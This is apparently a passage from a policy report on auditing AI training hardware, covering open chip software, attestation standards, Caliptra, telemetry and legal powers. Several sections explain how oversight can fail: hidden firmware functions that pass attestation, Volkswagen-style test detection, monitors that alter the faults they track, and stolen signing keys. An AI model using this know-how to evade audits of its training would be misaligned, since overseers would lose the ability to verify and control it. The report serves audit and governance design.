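Open, portable software would probably let more people build tools that read a model or its training code. It would help much less with attestation and firmware controls, because each chipmaker would still hold its own keys. It would also give auditors more kinds of chip to test on and governments more companies to deal with.

### More people could write tools, read code and compare chips

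Portability already helps toolmakers at the top of the stack. Meta originally designed PyTorch for Nvidia's GPUs, as Wheatley notes, but TorchTPU and TorchNeuron now connect it to Google's and Amazon's chips. A researcher who writes a hook on an Nvidia GPU can therefore try it on a TPU without learning to program one.

Open code lower in the stack would let outsiders read what they now have to infer. *SAGE* (2022) describes an attempt to verify, using only software, that an Nvidia GPU is running the right code. The method requires detailed knowledge of the chip's architecture, which Nvidia keeps closed. The paper concludes that GPU makers are better placed than outsiders to design such a check.

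Access to code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its flaws, though. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's local memory, in enough detail to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. The flaw affected chips from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, whose open ROCm software the researchers praise as "available for independent rigorous evaluation". They didn't find it on Nvidia's chips, whose software is closed. They discovered the flaw by running test programs, which they could do on both open and closed stacks.

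Portable software also lets an auditor use one maker's chip to check another's. If the same training step gives very different results on a TPU and an H100, at least one of them has a fault. A hidden function that altered the results on one maker's chips would be hard to miss this way, unless the other maker's chips had the same function. The auditor still has to allow for ordinary rounding differences, as when re-running training on another maker's hardware.

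### Carmakers and closed CUDA libraries

Carmakers have a strong commercial reason to inspect CUDA, because they have to show that the software in a car won't cause dangerous malfunctions. ISO 26262, the main standard for this, recommends measuring how much of the source code the tests run, which a carmaker can't easily do with a library that arrives as compiled code.

A published account describes carmakers that could not inspect Nvidia's closed CUDA libraries to assess their functional safety. One of Nvidia's competitors hosts the account, so it may exaggerate the problem. The wider concern has some independent support. In *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, Tabani et al. (2019) examined Apollo, a widely used self-driving system. They observe that much of the software in such systems comes from the mainstream market and wasn't designed for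 cars.

Nvidia generally answers such concerns by having outside experts certify its software. *Safe Travels* (Burke) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified version 5.2 of Nvidia's operating system for cars, which includes CUDA libraries, to ASIL B. According to NVIDIA (2025), TÜV SÜD later certified version 6.0 to ASIL D. Nvidia also runs an accredited inspection laboratory that checks whether carmakers and other partners have integrated its products safely.

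Closed software can still be assessed for certification, since an assessor can examine it under a confidentiality agreement. A similar arrangement could work for data-centre firmware, and Nvidia might accept it more readily than publication. But a carmaker that relies on the certificate still can't look for a problem the assessor didn't consider. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, so it might not cover a function that secretly altered an AI model's training, because that function could be working as its designer intended.

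Aviation shows that source code may not be enough either. *Cross-platform graphics subsystem for an ARINC 653-compatible real-time operating system* (2021) explains that certifying a cockpit display requires full access to the source code of its graphics software, and that certifying GPU drivers is nearly impossible unless the GPU's developers take part.

Researchers can avoid this dependence by using a chip with an open design, but such chips are currently much slower. *A RISC-V Multicore and GPU SoC Platform with a Qualifiable Software Stack* (Solé i Bonet, Wolf and Kosmidis, 2025) describes a prototype space computer built around Vortex, an open-source GPU. All of the computer's software either has a safety qualification for space or could get one. The GPU took 59 seconds to find the clouds in a satellite image, while the ordinary processor beside it took 33. The team deliberately built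 a tiny version of the GPU as a proof of concept, so a larger one would be faster. Still, nobody is close to training a frontier model on an open chip.

### Different chips, different faults

Using several kinds of chip creates faults that an auditor testing on only one kind would miss. Anthropic described some in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). The company was serving Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and for several weeks some users got noticeably worse answers.

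Anthropic's system sent some Claude requests to servers set up for much longer texts, a fault unrelated to the make of chip. Meanwhile, a configuration error on TPU servers made Claude occasionally choose nonsensical tokens, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question.

The hardest fault to find was in the compiler for TPUs. Anthropic's engineers had earlier worked around a problem in which parts of a calculation ran at different precisions and could drop the most probable next token. When they fixed the problem and removed the workaround, they exposed a bug in the fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared could also depend on which operations ran before and after the method, and on whether debugging tools were on.

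That last detail is a problem for anyone who monitors a model, because adding the monitor can change the fault. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the faults, and users' reports were confusing because the symptoms differed across platforms. An auditor who had tested Claude only on Nvidia's GPUs could have approved it while customers on TPUs were getting nonsense.

These faults occurred in running finished models, but training uses the same compilers and many of the same operations, so an auditor should expect faults specific to one make of chip there too. Labs that use only Nvidia's chips also have bugs. Anthropic had an advantage over an outside auditor because it could compare all three platforms and replace the approximate method with an exact one.

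Fragmentation also makes enforcement harder. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so a government can reach most of it with an order to one company. If that computing power were spread evenly over four makers, the government would need all four to add the same control, and labs could move to whichever added it last. The United States could manage this, because AMD, Google and Amazon are American too. Open code adds to the difficulty because an operator can delete a check from it, though not from signed firmware.

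### Ten tools on four stacks

The cost of supporting more chips depends heavily on whether they share an interface. Suppose auditors use ten tools and labs train on four software stacks. If each tool needs a separate version for each stack, toolmakers have to write

10 × 4 = 40 ports

If all the stacks support one interface, each tool needs one version for that interface, and each stack needs one connection to it:

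10 + 4 = 14 adapters

A shared interface would reduce the work of supporting n tools on m stacks from n × m ports to n + m connections to the interface. With ten tools, adding a fifth stack would take one adapter instead of ten ports.

The interface reduces the code to write, but Anthropic's experience suggests that somebody still has to test every tool on every stack. In the earlier example, porting a tool took three engineer-months and cost $120,000. Suppose each port or adapter takes two months to write, and each combination of tool and stack takes another month to test.

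| | Separate ports | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, at $80,000 each | $3.2 million | $1.12 million |
| Testing 40 combinations, at $40,000 each | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Total | $4.8 million | $2.72 million |

The interface cuts the writing by 65% but the total cost by only 43%. If AI agents could write the ports for almost nothing, both columns would come to about $1.6 million and the interface would save very little. Auditors could reduce testing costs by sharing their results, which is easier when the tools and tests are open.

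The calculation suits framework-level tools, such as one that saves activations, because PyTorch already provides most of the shared interface. A tool that depends on custom kernels benefits less.

### Huawei opens its software

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has opened much of CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. China Daily's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) reported the plan that August. In September, Huawei promised in *Ascend* (2025) to publish all of CANN's operators (ready-made operations) that month, and core components, including its libraries and kernel language, by December. Huawei also set up a technical steering committee and pledged 30,000 development boards a year.

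GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reported in February that Huawei had finished opening CANN, but some parts may still have been closed. Tech-Now's *Huawei's Open-Source AI Push at Huawei Connect 2025* described a plan to release the full source of everything except the compiler and the virtual instruction set, for which Huawei would open only the interfaces. In August 2026, Huawei went further and released the intermediate language on which its compiler is built, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*.

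*LiveCANNBench* (2026), a benchmark built by outsiders, tests AI coding agents on more than 400 programming tasks taken from CANN repositories. An auditor could use the same repositories to learn how CANN runs a model, which is more than Nvidia allows with cuBLAS or cuDNN.

Opening CANN doesn't give the United States any control over Huawei's chips. US export controls work on Nvidia's chips because Nvidia has to obey US law, and Congress can tell Nvidia what to build into its chips. Congress can't make Huawei add location checks or licensing to its Ascend chips, and Huawei wouldn't sign American firmware. China's government could probably require either feature, so an agreement covering these chips would need China's cooperation.

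The United States can still make Ascend chips riskier to use. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that companies using them could breach US export rules. It said it did not intend to act against people who obtained a chip only to analyse its technical capabilities. An American auditor could perhaps rely on that exception to examine a chip, but might want legal advice before running audits on an Ascend cluster.

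Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce chips with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. It expects the chips' real performance to be lower than this, because Huawei's CANN software is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. If opening CANN attracts enough outside programmers, the software could improve faster and close some of that gap.

A small share of the world's computing can still be enough for a dangerous training run. On paper, 880,000 H100s would make 88 clusters of 10,000 chips, as in the earlier example, and each could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a month. Half of Huawei's chips this year are a model designed for reading prompts, which leaves far fewer suitable for training. Even so, export controls alone can't keep every large training run on chips that the United States can influence.

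Gomes makes a related argument about restrictions on open-weight models. He expects people who lose access, and have no supervised alternative, to turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips and other settings that are harder to audit. He instead proposes wide access combined with chip-level attestation, under an international body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The argument is plausible for chips too, but without export controls, China would probably have much more computing power for training. A government has to weigh that against the visibility it loses by imposing controls.

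### Why attestation needs more than adapters

With attestation standards, an auditor needs less software but still has to trust just as many companies. A shared format could let one program check signed firmware reports from four makers' chips. The program would still need a root certificate and a set of reference values for each maker, and no adapter can generate AMD's or Nvidia's signatures.

Two sets of standards cover most of the attestation process. SPDM, from the industry group DMTF, defines the messages a device uses to send its certificates and signed measurements. RATS, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the roles in attestation and the formats for exchanging evidence and results. These roles include an "endorser", which vouches for the device, and a "reference value provider", which publishes the values its firmware measurements should match.

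Nvidia has adopted both standards for its recent networking chips, including the switch for the sixth generation of NVLink. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that others can build their own verifiers for these chips. But Nvidia remains both the endorser and the reference value provider, so anyone who builds one still has to trust Nvidia.

In April 2025, only one product in Nvidia's public service for reference values, the ConnectX-7 network card, used CoRIM, the format RATS is developing, according to a page on the IETF wiki. The GPUs used an older format. The CoRIM file followed an outdated draft and had to be edited before a standard tool could display it. Nvidia says it receives the user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity when someone uses its attestation service. An auditor could avoid sending this data by using saved copies of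 the reference files.

Combining evidence from two chipmakers is already awkward within one server. Intel describes a machine that has an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU and needs two verifiers, one run by each company. IETF's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a July draft, would give customers using such machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud one combined statement about the whole machine. Customers would have a simpler document to check but would still depend on both chipmakers.

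More makers mean more keys that a thief could steal, but also less damage from each theft. Suppose each of four chipmakers has a 2% chance of losing control of its signing keys in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

If four makers each supplied a quarter of the world's accelerators, a single theft would undermine attestation for 25% of them. With only one maker, the chance of a theft would be 2%, but a theft would undermine attestation for all of them.

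### An open root of trust

Caliptra is the most serious attempt to open the part of the chip that attestation depends on. It is a design for a small security block that chipmakers can add to a processor, GPU or storage drive. The block checks firmware when the chip starts, measures it and signs the results. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group, hosts it.

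Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design and firmware, and the project publishes its test results. *Caliptra 2.1*, which Bryankel (2025) wrote for Microsoft, says that outside firms also review each release. The full security subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates. At roughly four transistors per gate, excluding memory, that is less than 0.01% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, so its size is no reason to omit it.

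Caliptra's founders control the official design. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that anyone may contribute code or attend meetings, but that a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. Auditors and governments have no vote, and if each company has one, the other three can overrule Nvidia.

Even an open design requires trust in the chipmaker, which puts the keys into each chip, builds the circuits around Caliptra and writes most of the chip's firmware. An auditor would still have to take some chips apart to check them against the published design.

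Caliptra could still weaken the chipmaker's hold because it supports "owner authorization", in which both the chip's maker and its owner approve firmware. This is close to the second signature that would stop Nvidia from quietly removing a control, but the owner is usually a cloud company. A law or contract would have to give the owner's key to someone else before it could restrain the operator.

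Operators may also soon be able to issue their own identities to chips. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced that Google and AMD engineers would present a specification for this at an October conference. The chip creates a new key and uses its existing identity to prove that the key belongs to it, and the operator then issues a certificate. An auditor who enrolled chips this way could recognise them later without asking the maker, although the first enrolment would rely on the maker's certificate. According to the announcement, operators have until now needed a different proprietary arrangement for each vendor.

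It isn't clear how many AI accelerators contain Caliptra. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no products. After the 2022 launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that Microsoft and Google seemed certain to require it in every processor, network and storage chip they bought for their data centres. If they did, most chipmakers would have little choice but to include it.

### Shared names for telemetry

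Telemetry formats are easier to share because no secret key is involved. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, has defined common names for GPU readings. OpenLIT, which makes monitoring tools, offers one program that collects readings from Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs and reports them under these names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for GPU metrics* still marks the names as in development, so they could change.

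Cloud companies are also standardising how they manage accelerators. Blocker, Bodner and colleagues complain in *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* that the lack of a standard slows the introduction of each new chip. Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu report in *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases* that, in response, AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are working on a common profile for Redfish, a standard that data centres already use to manage servers.

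Chipmakers can use the same name for different measurements. Nvidia's basic utilisation figure can be 98% when the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, as in the earlier compute estimate. If another maker's figure measured how busy the matrix units were, a dashboard could label both "utilisation", and an auditor who compared them would badly misjudge how much training each cluster had done. A useful standard therefore has to define how each chip takes the measurement as well as what to call it.

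| Interface | What it makes common | Who backs or uses it | What each chipmaker still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's device interface | How a tool reaches a model | Google and Amazon, for their own chips | Compiler, kernels, rounding |
| SPDM | How a device sends signed measurements | Nvidia, on recent networking chips | Keys in the device |
| RATS formats | How verifiers read evidence and reference values | Nvidia, on some products; a draft covers Intel and Nvidia together | The reference values |
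| Caliptra | The design of the root of trust | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Manufacture, keys, other firmware |
| Redfish GPU profile | How operators manage accelerators | AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | Which sensors exist |
| OpenTelemetry names | What readings are called | OpenLIT | What each reading measures |

### The diagnostic port in cars

Since the 1996 model year, new cars in the United States have been required to have OBD-II, a standard diagnostic system with a common plug and set of fault codes. Regulators wanted cars to report failures in their pollution controls. Before OBD-II, a garage might need different equipment for each manufacturer.

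The port opened basic diagnosis to almost everyone. Independent mechanics could use one scanner on many makes, drivers could buy a cheap reader, and many states began inspecting newer cars through the port instead of testing their exhaust. Until the 2008 model year, carmakers could still use different signalling methods, so scanners had to support several. Carmakers also kept many codes and repair functions to themselves, which led to years of disputes over the right to repair.

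The Volkswagen emissions scandal showed how little the port could reveal about a dishonest manufacturer. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The port didn't expose this because it relayed data from the car's own software.

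Attestation would not have caught Volkswagen either. The cars were running the software the company had released, so a check against the manufacturer's reference values would have passed every one. If a chipmaker put a hidden function in its official firmware, the firmware would pass for the same reason.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the study. For accelerators, the nearest equivalents are measuring power with a probe the operator doesn't control and re-running training on another maker's chips. It is also harder for software to detect a test when the auditor chooses what to measure and when.

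Access to the code was very useful once people knew what to look for. *How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) analysed more than 900 versions of engine software and found signs of a test-detecting function in 406. The case supports both open code and independent measurement, but the measurement had to come first.

### What the law could require

Large buyers could demand open interfaces without waiting for new laws. Some of Nvidia's largest cloud customers have already pushed for Caliptra and common management tools. But they ask for features that protect them from chipmakers and intruders, and have less reason to ask for features that let outsiders monitor them. A government that buys a supercomputer could require documented counters, support for independent verifiers and space for an external power meter. Those terms would bind only the supplier of that machine, although the chipmaker might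 then offer the same features to everyone.

Competition law offers other ways to require interoperability, but none is well suited to oversight. The EU's Digital Markets Act can require very large platforms to work with other companies' products, but AI accelerators and their drivers do not clearly fall within its list of covered services, which includes cloud computing and operating systems. A condition on the Hugging Face deal could require Nvidia to support rival chips equally, but competition authorities would design it to protect competitors, not auditors.

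The EU's 2009 Software Directive lets a lawful user decompile a program when that is indispensable for making another program work with it, and voids contract terms that forbid this. The directive could override part of the CUDA licence's ban on reverse engineering, for instance if a toolmaker needed an undocumented interface. It would not clearly protect an auditor who decompiled firmware to look for hidden functions, because the auditor wouldn't be trying to make programs work together.

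Regulators sometimes oppose independent inspection. In July 2015, two months before it accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, the EPA opposed a copyright exemption that would have let car owners examine their vehicles' software. It feared that owners would use the exemption to disable pollution controls. Governments that rely on controls in chip firmware will face the same choice between allowing inspection and preventing tampering, since code that auditors can study is also easier for operators to attack.

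The EU's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers over labs than over chipmakers. The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these powers to begin in August 2026.

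These powers could overcome a lab's refusal, which is the obstacle that stops most outside auditors. It is less clear whether they cover a training run in progress, because the Act describes access to a model and doesn't mention installing monitors in a training cluster. They also don't let the Commission order Nvidia, as a chipmaker, to publish firmware or sign a new version. Experts allowed to study a model on a lab's TPUs would still need tools that work there.
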